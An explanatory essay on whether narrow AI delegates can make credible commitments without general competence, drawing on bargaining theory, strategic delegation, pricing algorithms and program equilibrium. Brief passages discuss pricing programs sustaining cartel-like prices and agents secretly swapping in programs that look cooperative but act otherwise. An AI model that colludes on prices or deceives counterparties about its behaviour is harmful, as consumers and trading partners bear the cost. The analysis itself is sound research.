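# Whether delegated AI agents can make credible commitments without general competence

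## Commitment, delegation and the jobs an enforcer does

A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others have good reason to expect its maker to carry out, even when the maker would by then gain from breaking it. Economists have studied such commitments since at least the 1950s, mainly among people, firms and states. They now also matter for AI agents, which are programs built on AI models that can negotiate, place orders and make payments without a person approving every step. An agent that bargains or acts for someone else is a delegate, and the person, firm or AI system it acts for is its principal. Anyone who makes a deal with a delegate needs a reason to believe that the deal will be honored.

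Suppose a bakery chain and a flour mill each deploy a delegate, and the delegates agree on the sale of ten tonnes of flour at a fixed price. Either the bakery must pay before it has the flour, or the mill must deliver before it has the money. Each side gains 3 if both keep the agreement and 1 if neither does, since both can then do some lesser business elsewhere. If only one side keeps it, the side that cheats gains 5 and the other gains 0. The table lists the bakery's gain first.

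| | Mill delivers | Mill keeps the flour |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery pays | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Bakery does not pay | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by cheating whatever the other does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), yet both prefer a kept agreement to none. Taking turns does not help. Once the bakery has paid, the mill gains 3 by delivering the flour or 5 by keeping it, so it keeps it. The bakery's delegate can foresee this and does not pay, since paying would leave the bakery with 0 instead of 1. Both firms end up with 1. The same reasoning applies with the roles reversed if the mill goes first.

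A promise from the mill's delegate changes none of these numbers. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes promises between AI agents as "cheap talk", the economists' term for messages that are free to send and bind nobody. The problem is worse for AI agents than for most human traders, because a deployer can start and end them at will, and they may never build a reputation worth protecting. More information does not solve it because, as Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, the players of this game already know everything relevant. They lack a way for one of them to bind itself to cooperate if, and only if, the other does. If the mill could bind itself to deliver once paid, the bakery would compare 3 with 1 and pay.

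A commitment device is anything that makes a commitment credible by removing options or changing their payoffs. The mill could put its flour in a warehouse whose lock opens when the payment arrives, so that it can't keep both the flour and the payment. It could also accept a penalty for non-delivery. Any penalty above 2 is enough, since cheating then brings in less than 3. Both devices depend on an enforcer, which is the program, agent or institution that makes an agreement hold by blocking or penalising breach.

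*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes making a commitment from making it credible. An actor makes a commitment when it binds itself to a course of action, so that going back on it is impossible or would leave the actor much worse off. The commitment is credible when other actors believe that it will follow through. The mill may therefore be bound while the bakery has no way of knowing it, or the bakery may believe a promise that binds nobody. The definition at the head of this section is slightly stricter, because it also requires the other actors to have good reason for their belief.

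### How giving up options can strengthen a bargainer

A bargainer can gain by limiting his own choices. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, writes that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself", and illustrates this with the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who would like to pay only $16,000. If he says he will go no higher, the seller has little reason to believe him, because she knows he would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. But suppose he first makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $19,000, he would now gain $1,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet. He does better by walking away at any price above $16,000, so a seller who can see the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

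The same essay describes delegation as one way of doing this. A principal can send an agent whose instructions are hard or impossible to change, provided the other side can see the instructions and that they are fixed. The principal can also hand the matter to someone with different incentives. For example, an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private motorist because it has a reputation to maintain for future accidents.

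The flour deal calls for a promise, which differs slightly from the commitment the house buyer needs. The seller must be unable to release the buyer from that commitment, whereas the party who receives a promise can enforce it or waive it. Bargainers need a promise whenever their agreement leaves any incentive to cheat. Schelling's example is the legal "right" of a corporation to be sued. It looks like a burden once a lawsuit arrives, but without it few people would lend the corporation money or sign a contract with it.

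The power to commit also serves threats. A person who threatens mutual harm does not want to carry out the threat, before or after the event, so the threat works only if he has bound himself to it. The mill does the same when it binds itself to deliver flour after it has been paid. Both commit to a response they would otherwise avoid. For this reason, Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), treated threats and promises as two aspects of a single tactic of conditional self-commitment. Hammond and colleagues call the ability to commit "dual-use" and give the example of ransomware, which works better when the hacker can credibly promise to restore the victim's data after payment.

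### Leskelä's argument about enforcement

Anni Leskelä applied these ideas to advanced AI systems in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, a 2020 post written at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. Leskelä asked how such systems might bind themselves when several of them are powerful, none dominates, and no outside law can be reliably enforced over all of them.

She defines commitment ability as an agent's ability to give others a model of its future behaviour that matches its own model of itself, or its genuine intentions. This defines transparency more than binding, and she says it departs from ordinary usage. A mill that everyone correctly expects to cheat would have high commitment ability by this definition, although nobody would pay it in advance. She calls the more familiar idea a commitment mechanism, which is a way of binding oneself more strongly to certain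 actions so that outsiders can recognise the binding, such as visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken.

She then names three properties that a good approach to commitment should have, and adds that none of her candidates obviously has them all:

- It should cover a wide range of contracts. Lending a camera to a sibling feels safer than lending it to a stranger, but only because of circumstances that do not carry over to other deals.
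- It should not depend heavily on one AI architecture or paradigm, or it should at least fit the directions in which AI development is likely to go.
- Its costs should compare well with what the bargaining agents stand to lose by spending their resources on it.

A principal might try to make a credible commitment by appointing a delegate whose incentives differ from its own, as a firm does with a manager whom it pays to keep the company in the market. Leskelä's first objection is that outsiders must already have grounds to believe that the delegate's incentives are different. If the delegate is as complex internally as its principal, they may not understand it any better. One answer she considers is to use the delegate for only one specific bargain and train it in a mostly transparent way, with the details of the training procedure open to observers. Outsiders might well be able to understand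 such a delegate. Her second objection is that it is unclear how well a single bargain can be separated from enforcing it in the environment, and enforcement would "presumably require a more generally competent agent to be crucially involved".

If this claim is right, it seriously weakens the case for a narrow delegate. The reason for building one was that a generally competent system is hard to inspect, but the claim implies that such a system is still needed when somebody has to pay or deliver.

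She qualifies the claim with "presumably" and does not prove it or say which part of enforcement needs the wider competence. Her closest thing to a supporting argument is a comparison with modular minds, whose parts an observer could inspect one at a time. She doubts that such parts can ever be fully separate, because an agent could put a trustworthy-looking module to underhand use. This worry is reasonable when a single agent controls the modules, but it applies less when the delegate belongs to the mill and the enforcer belongs to nobody in the deal.

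The forum version of her post, *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, has the same passage, and one reader there was more optimistic. The reader thought that verifying a neural network's behaviour could be enough in some situations, if an agent has bound itself in advance to using that network, for instance through a blockchain. That would settle which delegate decides, but someone would still have to carry out the decision, such as by delivering the flour to the bakery.

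### Five jobs

Enforcement involves several kinds of work. According to Schelling, it needs both some authority that can punish or coerce and an ability to tell whether punishment is due. The flour deal shows why more power to punish cannot make up for a limited ability to tell when punishment is due.

Suppose that the enforcer imposes a penalty *p*. It catches a fraction *q* of breaches, and it also wrongly penalises a fraction *f* of the mills that did deliver. Once the bakery has paid, the mill can expect 3 − *fp* if it delivers and 5 − *qp* if it does not. It delivers only if

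(*q* − *f*) × *p* > 2.

An enforcer that never errs needs a penalty just above 2. One that catches 90% of breaches and wrongly penalises 10% of honest mills needs 2.5. If it catches only 60% and wrongly penalises 40%, it needs a penalty of 10. An honest mill would then expect 3 − 0.4 × 10 = −1 from the deal, which is less than the 1 it gets by not trading, so it will not sign. If the enforcer penalises honest and dishonest mills equally often, no penalty works.

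For the question of competence a finer division is more useful. An enforcement arrangement has five jobs to do.

1. **Fixing the terms.** The bakery wants flour that makes good bread, which is hard to put in a contract. The delegates may settle for a minimum protein content, which a laboratory can measure. Schelling noted that parties often have to write a bargain around something observable that is not what they really care about, as when a firm pays a salesman by his sales because it cannot see his effort.

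2. **Establishing the facts.** Did a lorry arrive, what did it carry, and what did the laboratory find? A fact is verifiable if an enforcer, and not only the parties, can establish it. A baker may know perfectly well that the flour is poor and still be unable to show this to anyone else.

3. **Deciding whether there was a breach.** The lorry comes two days late because a flood closed the road, and the contract does not mention floods. Both sides may agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the mill broke its word. An enforcer that decides such questions, or the part of it that does so, is an arbiter.

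4. **Acting on the decision.** This can mean releasing money from escrow (money or goods that a third party holds until stated conditions are met), collecting a penalty, or barring the mill from a marketplace. It may take very little thought. It does take control over something that the parties value.

5. **Keeping the arrangement from being undone or evaded.** Schelling found this weakness in his own example. The seller of the house can go to the third party behind the bet, offer a modest sum for releasing the buyer, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, in which case the third party gets nothing. In the flour deal, the mill might demand a higher price once the bakery has dropped its other suppliers, or its owners might move their assets to a new company before a penalty falls due.

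Different people and programs can do these jobs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents deal with those of other organisations, lists several of them as separate controls. Standards of conduct, named arbitrators, standards of evidence and cancellation periods go into the contract or the platform's terms. Binding mechanisms such as smart contracts (programs on a blockchain that carry out agreed terms) and records of past conduct are part of a separate layer of infrastructure. The framework adds that parties can contest or unwind an agreement "only at human speed". An escrow program could therefore take a second to release the bakery's money but have to wait a month for a person to decide about the flood. Leskelä's presumption may hold for the decision but not for the payment.

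### Three questions about competence

Narrow competence is the ability to do one fixed kind of task, such as checking a proof or releasing a payment. General competence is the ability to understand and act well in many kinds of situation, including unforeseen ones. The two differ in range, so a chess program that can beat every human player may still be unable to interpret a delivery note.

A delegate may not need much competence to make a credible commitment. A delegate with a fixed price limit that the other side can see needs little skill to hold to it. Skill can even get in the way. Schelling observed that a sophisticated negotiator may find it difficult to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate man. A simple delegate may agree to bad terms, but that is a different failing from being unable to commit.

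How competent the enforcer must be depends on the job. Releasing payment when a warehouse receipt arrives is a fixed task, but deciding whether a flood excuses a late delivery requires some understanding of the roads, what delays the trade considers normal, and what the two firms would probably have written into their contract had they thought of floods.

An enforcer that only has to check actions can be much less competent than the delegate. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) describe a small program that can hold a far more capable agent to formal terms. This works because the agent has to supply a proof that each action respects the contract, and checking a proof is much easier than finding one. They leave clauses that need judgement, such as whether a hotel suits a family, to an expert whom the parties appoint. Leskelä, by contrast, imagines an arbitrator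 much more capable than the agents it serves, because it has to read their intentions.

Her phrase "more generally competent" most naturally compares the enforcer with the narrow delegate. On that reading, the enforcer needs broader competence than the delegate but need not be more capable than the principals, so an ordinary court would qualify. The case is more worrying when the generally competent agent is the principal itself. The bakery could then understand the mill's delegate completely and still depend on the mill, which it cannot understand. An independent enforcer removes much of that dependence, provided that both sides can trust it and that it has real power over them. Someone would first have to build such an enforcer in the world Leskelä had in mind, where no law is strong enough to bind every system.

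## Giving a delegate different incentives from its principal's

The mill in the flour deal gains by keeping the flour once the bakery has paid, and the bakery knows it. Suppose the mill's owner puts a delegate in charge of deliveries and pays it a commission of 0.5 for each paid order it delivers, and nothing for flour that stays in the warehouse. The delegate does better by delivering. If the bakery knows about the commission, and knows that the owner cannot withdraw it or overrule the delegate, it can expect its flour and will pay in advance. The mill then earns 2.5 (3 less the commission) instead of 1. For an AI delegate, the commission would be a term in the objective that its developer trains or programs it to pursue.

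Economists call this strategic delegation. The principal sets the delegate's objective, and the other side sees it before the delegates play. Vickers formalized the idea in 1985 with a game of appointing agents that, as Leskelä describes it, comes before the game the agents play. The managers in Vickers's model cared about sales volume as well as profit.

### A manager who counts sales as well as profit

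Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, asked what incentives the owners of two competing firms would choose for their managers. The owners care only about profit. Each of them nevertheless pays her manager according to a weighted sum,

*α* × profit + (1 − *α*) × sales revenue,

and is free to choose any weight *α*. Both managers learn both weights, and then each decides how much to produce.

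If the firm sells *q* units at price *p* and each unit costs *c* to make, its profit is (*p* − *c*)*q* and its revenue is *pq*. The weighted sum is then (*p* − *αc*)*q*, so a manager with weight *α* behaves exactly like an owner whose unit cost is *αc*. If *α* is below 1, he treats production as cheaper than it is, so he produces more.

Suppose two firms each have a unit cost of 6 and sell in a market where the price is 18 minus total output. A decision-maker who sees a unit cost of *k*, and expects the rival to make *r* units, does best by making (18 − *k* − *r*)/2. If both owners run their own firms, each firm makes 4 units, the price is 10, and each firm's profit is 16.

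If only one owner appoints a manager, with a weight of 0.5, he acts as though a unit cost 3 and makes (15 − *r*)/2 units, while the rival still makes (12 − *r*)/2. Both rules hold only when the manager makes 6 units and the rival 3. At a price of 9, the first firm earns 18 and its rival 9. The owner could not have got this result by announcing that she would make 6 units herself, because against a rival that makes 3 she would rather make 4.5. Her manager does prefer to make 6, so the rival does best by making only 3.

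The rival's owner can do the same. When each owner chooses a weight with the other's choice in mind, both choose 0.6. The table shows each firm's profit when its manager has a weight of either 0.6 or 1, where a manager with a weight of 1 pursues only profit. It lists the first firm's profit first.

| | Rival's weight is 1 | Rival's weight is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| First firm's weight is 1 | 16, 16 | 10.24, 17.92 |
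| First firm's weight is 0.6 | 17.92, 10.24 | 11.52, 11.52 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Each owner gains by appointing the aggressive manager whatever the other does, but when both do so, each firm produces 4.8 units and earns 11.52 instead of 16. Buyers benefit, since the price falls from 10 to 8.4. An owner therefore benefits from the power to commit only if the other lacks it. The effect shrinks as the number of competitors grows, because each has less influence on the others. By Fershtman and Judd's method, the weight in this example would be about 0.82 with ten firms and 0.98 with a hundred.

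According to Fershtman and Judd, an owner gives her manager unusual incentives instead of ordering him to make 6 units because she does not yet know demand or costs when she writes the contract, and wants someone to observe them and adjust. If she did know, both owners could write contracts that fixed a quantity. The ordinary outcome of 4 units each would then also be an equilibrium, since a manager under a fixed order does not react to anyone else's incentives.

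The need to adjust to changing conditions also limits how far an owner should distort a manager's incentives. A manager with a weight of 0.6 counts only 60% of every change in cost, so he responds too weakly when his firm's materials become more expensive. Fershtman and Judd found that owners move back towards plain profit incentives when costs vary widely and the two firms' costs do not move together. A principal who relies on her delegate to judge local conditions therefore loses more by using him as a commitment device.

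### Firms that compete on price

The best distortion can go in the opposite direction. Suppose the two firms sell similar but not identical goods and choose prices instead of quantities. Each sells 39 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price, still at a unit cost of 6. If the owners set prices themselves, each firm charges 17 and earns 242. In Fershtman and Judd's solution for this kind of market, each owner gives her manager a weight of 1.25 on profit and therefore −0.25 on sales revenue, so the manager acts as though each unit costs 7.5. Each firm then charges 18 and earns 252.

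When firms compete on price, a soft manager is useful because a rival who expects a high price raises his own. A tough manager is useful when firms compete on quantity, because a rival who expects high output cuts his own. *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (Sklivas, 1987) also found that delegation brings firms that compete on quantity closer to perfect competition and firms that compete on price closer to collusion.

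Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) studied the use of delegation for cooperation in *Observable Contracts*. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a later paper on commitment devices, cites their work for "partial folk theorems in one-shot games". Folk theorems show that when players meet repeatedly, a wide range of outcomes, many of them cooperative, can be stable because the players can punish each other later. With delegates under visible contracts, some of these outcomes become stable even in a game played once. For example, the mill's delegate, with its commission, makes cooperation possible although the mill and the bakery may never meet again.

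The evidence that firms design managers' pay for this purpose is weaker than the theory. *Executive compensation in oligopolies* (2000) tested a model of this kind on pay, sales and profit data and failed to confirm its predictions. Firms can reward sales for many reasons, so a revenue bonus is not in itself a sign of strategic delegation.

### What happens when the rival cannot see the contract

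In the example with quantities, the owner gained because her rival cut output from 4 units to 3. He did this only because he knew about the manager's contract. If he cannot see the contract and expects ordinary profit-seeking, he makes 4 units whatever it contains. A manager with a weight of 0.5 then makes 5.5 units, the price falls to 8.5, and the firm earns 13.75. The owner would have earned 16 if the manager's incentives had matched her own.

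She might tell the rival about the contract, hoping he believes her. If he did, he would make 3 units. But then she would do better with a manager who pursued only profit, since that manager would make 4.5 units and earn her 20.25 instead of 18. The rival can work this out, so he does not believe her, and both firms return to 4 units.

Fershtman and Judd acknowledged this assumption and defended it by arguing that firms rarely alter managers' contracts, that managers who compete repeatedly would learn each other's incentives, and that each owner wants her rival to know her manager's incentives. The last argument does little to support the assumption, because an owner also wants her rival to believe in an aggressive contract that she has not signed.

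Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, examined whether a principal can commit in advance through a contract that outsiders cannot observe. He found that such a contract cannot change the Nash equilibrium outcomes (those in which no player gains by changing strategy alone) if everyone knows that some contract solves the usual problems of getting an agent to do his job, and that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. When these conditions fail, he showed, a hidden contract can still commit the principal to some extent. This is plausible because even the best contract may then leave the agent with incentives that differ from the principal's, and outsiders can sometimes predict the difference without reading the contract.

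Koçkesen and Ok (2002) added a further qualification in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* by studying games in which the players move in turn. In their example, a proposer offers a responder either $1 or $5 out of $6 and keeps the rest. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who plays without a delegate will accept $1, so the proposer offers $1.

Now the responder can pay an agent to answer in his place. The contract is either tough, rewarding the agent only for refusing the low offer or accepting the high one, or soft, rewarding him for accepting either. The proposer knows he is facing an agent but doesn't know which contract the agent has. A low offer earns the proposer $5 if the contract is soft and nothing if it is tough, while a high offer earns him $1 in either case. He should therefore make the high offer if he thinks the chance of a tough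 contract is above four in five.

Koçkesen and Ok argue that the proposer has good reason to expect a hired agent to reject a low offer, even though the agent's contract is hidden. Hiring an agent costs money, and a responder who was content with the low offer could have accepted it himself without that expense. There is also an equilibrium in which the responder hires nobody because the proposer would expect any agent to accept a low offer. Koçkesen and Ok consider the beliefs behind this equilibrium unreasonable, but they need an extra assumption about how people interpret unexpected moves to rule it out. The one experiment they discuss, which Fershtman and Gneezy published in 2001, gave results that did not fit any of the theories well. In that experiment, unlike in Koçkesen and Ok's model, the player with a delegate could not choose to play for himself.

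Their argument does not change the result in the output example, because the firms choose at the same time and the game has a single equilibrium. Katz's result still holds there. Nor does their argument make the flour deal credible, although the mill moves after the bakery. Koçkesen and Ok show that hidden delegation can produce only outcomes that are already Nash equilibria of the game without delegates. A deal in which the bakery pays and the mill delivers is not one of them, because the mill gains by keeping the flour if the bakery pays. With a hidden contract, the mill's owner would therefore appoint a delegate who keeps the flour, and the bakery would expect this.

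The responder is in a better position because his agent's toughness is a threat. When the threat works, the proposer makes the high offer and the agent has nothing to refuse, so the responder pays only the agent's fee. A promise that works, however, must be carried out at a cost each time, and an owner who can hide her delegate's contract will always be tempted to save that cost. Hidden delegation may therefore strengthen threats but not the promises that trade depends on. Even the threat works only if the principal and delegate cannot easily rewrite their contract once play has begun.

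### Pricing programs as narrow delegates

Online retailers already delegate pricing to algorithms that do nothing else. These programs set prices by a formula, often using competitors' prices as inputs. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) treats them as commitment devices and links them to research on strategic delegation. A firm usually rewrites its program less often than the program changes prices. Between rewrites, the firm follows a fixed rule, so competitors can anticipate its reactions.

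The earlier pricing example shows the effect. The first firm sets its price on Sunday and keeps it for a week. The second runs a program that checks that price and charges 12.75 plus a quarter of it, which is the most profitable reply. The first firm knows that if it raises its price by 1, its rival's price will rise by 0.25. It therefore charges about 17.79, and the program charges 17.20. The first firm earns about 243 and the second about 251. If they chose their prices at the same time, each would charge 17 and earn 242.

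Nobody in this example has colluded or threatened to punish anyone. In Brown and MacKay's more general model, the faster firm also charges less than its rival and earns more profit, and both firms can charge more than they would if they set prices simultaneously. If every firm's program responds to the others' prices, even simple linear formulas can support the prices a cartel would choose.

To see whether retailers behave this way, they collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from the five largest online sellers of such medicines in the United States, from April 2018 to October 2019. Two of the sellers could change a price within an hour, one did so daily, and two only early on Sunday mornings. For identical products, the daily seller charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the two weekly sellers about 30% more.

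The fast sellers also reacted to the slow ones. When one of the weekly sellers changed a product's price, the fastest seller made 13% more price changes than usual for that product over the next 72 hours, and the other fast seller made 34% more. Brown and MacKay compared these weeks with weeks in which the slow seller could have changed the price but did not, which makes a common shock a less likely explanation.

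Brown and MacKay then fitted a model to the market and estimated that, compared with simultaneous price-setting, the differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and reduced the benefit to consumers by 4%. These figures depend on the model, since nobody observed the same five retailers without their programs. The timing data are direct evidence that the fast sellers respond to their rivals, but weaker evidence of commitment, because Brown and MacKay did not see the programs and had to infer that the retailers seldom rewrote them.

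Smaller sellers can buy the same kind of delegate ready-made. In a letter to the UK's competition authority, MacKay and Brown described a service that responds to competitors' price changes within 90 seconds for $249 a month, or hourly for $79. The service lets a seller fix rules in advance for how its prices will react.

Such a rule can be reliable and still be foolish. Brown and MacKay describe two Amazon booksellers who used programs to price the same book. One program charged 0.9983 times the rival's price, and the other charged 1.270589 times the first one's. Both programs did what their owners had committed them to do, and each round of updates raised the prices by about 27% until the book reached nearly $24 million.

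### Choosing the objective of a learning agent

If the delegate is a program that learns from experience, its principal can fix other things in advance. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021) studies users who each tell a learning agent what they want, then have it play a repeated game for them. The agents try to minimise regret, the gap between what they earned and what the best fixed choice would have earned in hindsight. The paper treats the users' declarations as a game of their own and examines when honesty is an equilibrium in it.

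Users often gain by misinforming their own agents, for the reason that Fershtman and Judd identified. In the output example, an owner can in effect commit herself by telling her agent that a unit costs 3 when it costs 6, which gives the agent the same objective as a manager with a weight of 0.5. If the two agents settle into the equilibrium of the game as their users described it, her agent makes 6 units, the other makes 3, and she earns 18.

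This works even if the rival's agent never reads the false declaration, because the agent observes high output round after round and learns to produce less. Repeated play can therefore partly substitute for a visible contract, as Fershtman and Judd expected it would among managers. But this lasts only while the objective stays the same, and an owner whose rival has learned to make 3 units would gain by secretly correcting the false figure.

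Recent papers on pricing study similar choices. In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026), firms choose how quickly their programs learn. Any positive learning speeds bring prices down to the competitive level in finite time, but in equilibrium the firms can choose speeds that keep prices high for a long period first. A firm can therefore influence how its rival's program behaves by fixing a single number at the start.

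A firm can commit to a rule that raises prices without looking hostile or collusive. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2025) treat deploying an algorithm as the first move in a leader-follower game. According to the summary in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), they show that prices rise above the competitive level when the leader uses any low-regret algorithm and the follower approximately optimises against it. The leader can therefore use an ordinary learning algorithm that was not designed to manipulate the rival.

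Commitment alone does not determine prices. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) reports an experiment in which each participant designed a complete pricing program, which then competed with another participant's program for 50 periods and could not be revised during that time. In theory, this game has equilibria in which prices are competitive, equilibria in which both programs keep prices high, and equilibria in which prices cycle. Two firms with fully binding programs may therefore still need a way to coordinate on one equilibrium.

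Experiments outside pricing suggest that people also use delegates to bind themselves. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, reports that handing a decision to an autonomous agent seems to act as a behavioural commitment. Delegating stops participants from changing course mid-game and reduces their emotional reactions to what others do. The review also notes that delegation can lead to more selfish behaviour and even cheating, so others should not always welcome a delegate that sticks to its course.

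### The competence that the delegate needs

None of these delegates needs general competence. The manager with a weight of 0.5 has to estimate demand and his rival's output, subtract, and divide by two. The fast pricing program multiplies one number and adds another. Making either more capable in other fields would not strengthen the commitment.

Choosing the delegate's incentives takes more understanding of the situation. If an owner moved the aggressive manager with a weight of 0.5 into the market where firms set prices, while her rival kept to plain profit, her profit would fall from 242 to about 233. She therefore has to know whether her rival will respond to aggression by retreating or by fighting back. But only the principal needs this competence, and she uses it before the delegate starts work. The rival has to understand the finished incentive, not the principal who chose it.

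The incentive creates a commitment when the other side can see it and the principal cannot change it or get round it. Fershtman and Judd assume both conditions, but real owners can dismiss a manager or pay him a private bonus, and a retailer can edit its program at any time. Leskelä's first objection is that outsiders may have no grounds to believe in the delegate's incentives. Publishing an AI delegate's objective answers this only if outsiders can check that the running system has that objective (or was trained in a way that reliably produces it) and that its principal will not alter it.

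Pricing also avoids much of the enforcement that Leskelä had in mind. When a program posts a price, it has already done what its rule required, and the rival can read the price on the website, so nobody has to judge whether the program followed its rule. The mill's delegate differs because its decision to deliver has little effect unless it also controls the flour.

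## Checking what a delegate will do before dealing with it

A commission for each delivered order makes the mill's promise credible only if the bakery knows that the delegate works for that commission. When the delegate is a computer program, the bakery can try to check this by examining its code. Before the deal, the mill and the bakery exchange their delegates' code, and each looks at what the other's delegate would do.

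In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz described games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program takes the other's text as input and returns an action, such as paying or delivering. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could earn more by changing only their own program.

### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz's example is a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise defects. Suppose the bakery and the mill both submit this program, written so that it tells the bakery to pay and the mill to deliver. The programs match, so the bakery pays, the mill delivers, and each earns 3. If the mill submits anything else, the bakery's program does not pay, and the mill earns at most 1. Neither firm gains by switching programs, even if they never meet again.

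This arrangement is brittle. As Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), the program will defect against a version of itself that differs only in a comment, a note to human readers that doesn't affect what the program does. Two firms that wrote their programs separately would almost never produce the same text, so they would have to agree on it beforehand. A software update at one firm would end the cooperation until the other installed it too.

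*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program that responds to the other program's behaviour instead of its text. It cooperates with some small probability. Otherwise, it simulates the other program, with itself as the opponent, and does whatever the other program does in the simulation.

Suppose both firms submit this program and set the probability at 0.05. The bakery's program has a 5% chance of paying at once. If it doesn't, it runs the mill's program, which has a 5% chance of delivering at once and otherwise runs the bakery's program, and so on. The chain would never end without the 5% chance of cooperating outright, which stops it after an average of 1/0.05 = 20 nested calls, counting the first. Each earlier call then copies that cooperation, so both firms always cooperate and earn 3.

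A mill that always keeps the flour gets the bakery's money only 5% of the time, so it earns 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 instead of 3. A mill that randomly delivers half the time earns about 2.34. A lower probability reduces what cheats earn but lengthens the chain. At 0.01, a mill that always keeps the flour earns 1.04, and the average chain has 100 calls. With these payoffs, the probability must not exceed one third, because above that the mill could gain by occasionally keeping the flour.

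Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. His program uses a simulation in place of the previous round. The method works less well with more than two players, because the program cannot run more than one simulation without risking endless recursion (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, 2024). If a haulier joined the flour deal and every program simulated both of the others, each call would start 1.9 further calls on average, and the process would finish only about one time in 19.

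A program can also look for a proof that the other program will cooperate. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz and colleagues (2014) studied programs that cooperate only if they find such a proof. Two copies of such a program will cooperate, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, which states that if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true", it can also prove X. Let X be the statement that the program cooperates with its copy. If there is a proof of X, the program will find it and cooperate, which makes X true. The system can prove this implication, so it can prove X, and the two copies cooperate.

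The original version sets no limit on the length of the proof, so no real computer could run it. Critch developed a version with a limited search. It ignores comments and spacing in the other side's code, and nobody can exploit it, because it never cooperates without a proof that the other side will too. But it can fail to recognise a willing partner. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved that Critch's version defects against a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. The second program finds no such proof, so it cooperates and gets nothing.

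Simulating and proof-based programs also cooperate with a program that always cooperates, although they could earn 5 by defecting against it. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes a stricter program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent would, with high probability, defect against a program that always defects.

Adam Kalai and three co-authors extended the theory in 2010 with a "commitment folk theorem". In a two-player game, conditional commitments can support any combination of payoffs that the players could reach together and that gives each at least as much as it could secure alone. The deal can be lopsided. For example, the firms' programs might trade normally three times in four and have the mill deliver for free the fourth time. The bakery would then earn 3.5 on average and the mill 2.25, which is still better for the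 mill than 1. Being able to commit therefore does not determine how the two sides will divide the gains.

### What these games assume

The copy-checking program only needs to compare two texts, yet it can make a fully credible commitment because the rules of the game supply everything else. Somebody has already reduced the deal to a table of actions and payoffs, so nobody has to work out what counts as good flour or a late delivery. The rules also ensure that whatever action a program returns is carried out. A real mill could submit an honest program that returns "deliver" and then not send the lorry.

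Enforcement is therefore built into the game and requires no resources, so results about program equilibrium cannot confirm or refute Leskelä's presumption about enforcement. They do show that even a tiny delegate can make a conditional promise that others can check.

The theory also assumes that the program a player reads is the program that acts. Duclaux and colleagues drop this assumption. They say a player has "undetectable deviations" if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but takes whatever action the player prefers. If both players can do this and neither randomises over programs, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. In the flour deal, each player then gets 1. Katz's result about hidden contracts follows the same logic.

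Most real cases lie between full transparency and none. To study them, Duclaux and colleagues took eight small programs and gave each one only a set of probabilities about which program it was facing. A program cooperated if the total probability of the opponents it was willing to cooperate with reached a threshold, which was its level of caution. They measured transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed.

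With signals based on how programs behave and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population in which higher-earning programs spread reached it. At a caution level of 0.5, cooperation required a transparency of only 0.14, while programs that required certainty needed complete transparency to cooperate.

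The bakery may therefore be able to deal with a delegate that it only partly understands. How sure it needs to be depends on the stakes. If it expects the mill's delegate to deliver with probability *r*, it earns 3*r* on average by paying in advance and 1 by not trading, so it should pay whenever *r* is above one third. If a missed delivery ruined a large order and left the bakery with −20 instead of 0, *r* would have to be above about 0.91.

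The simulation's thresholds are less informative about a dishonest mill, because the players could choose only from a fixed set of eight programs and could not write a new one designed to look cooperative.

### What outsiders can learn about a neural network

The most capable AI delegates are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why one network cannot simply read another as a program reads code. First, a network that takes all of another's weights as input has to grow, and the other must then grow to read the larger one. Second, weights do not identify behaviour in any simple way. Reordering a network's internal units changes the list of weights but not what the network does, and training from two random starting points can produce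 similar behaviour with very different weights.

Comparing texts is therefore of little use unless the two networks are exact copies, and it may not be feasible to prove how a large network will behave. The bakery can still look for evidence about which model the mill is running, how the mill trained it, and how it will act in a new situation. Good evidence about one of these does not make up for missing evidence about the others.

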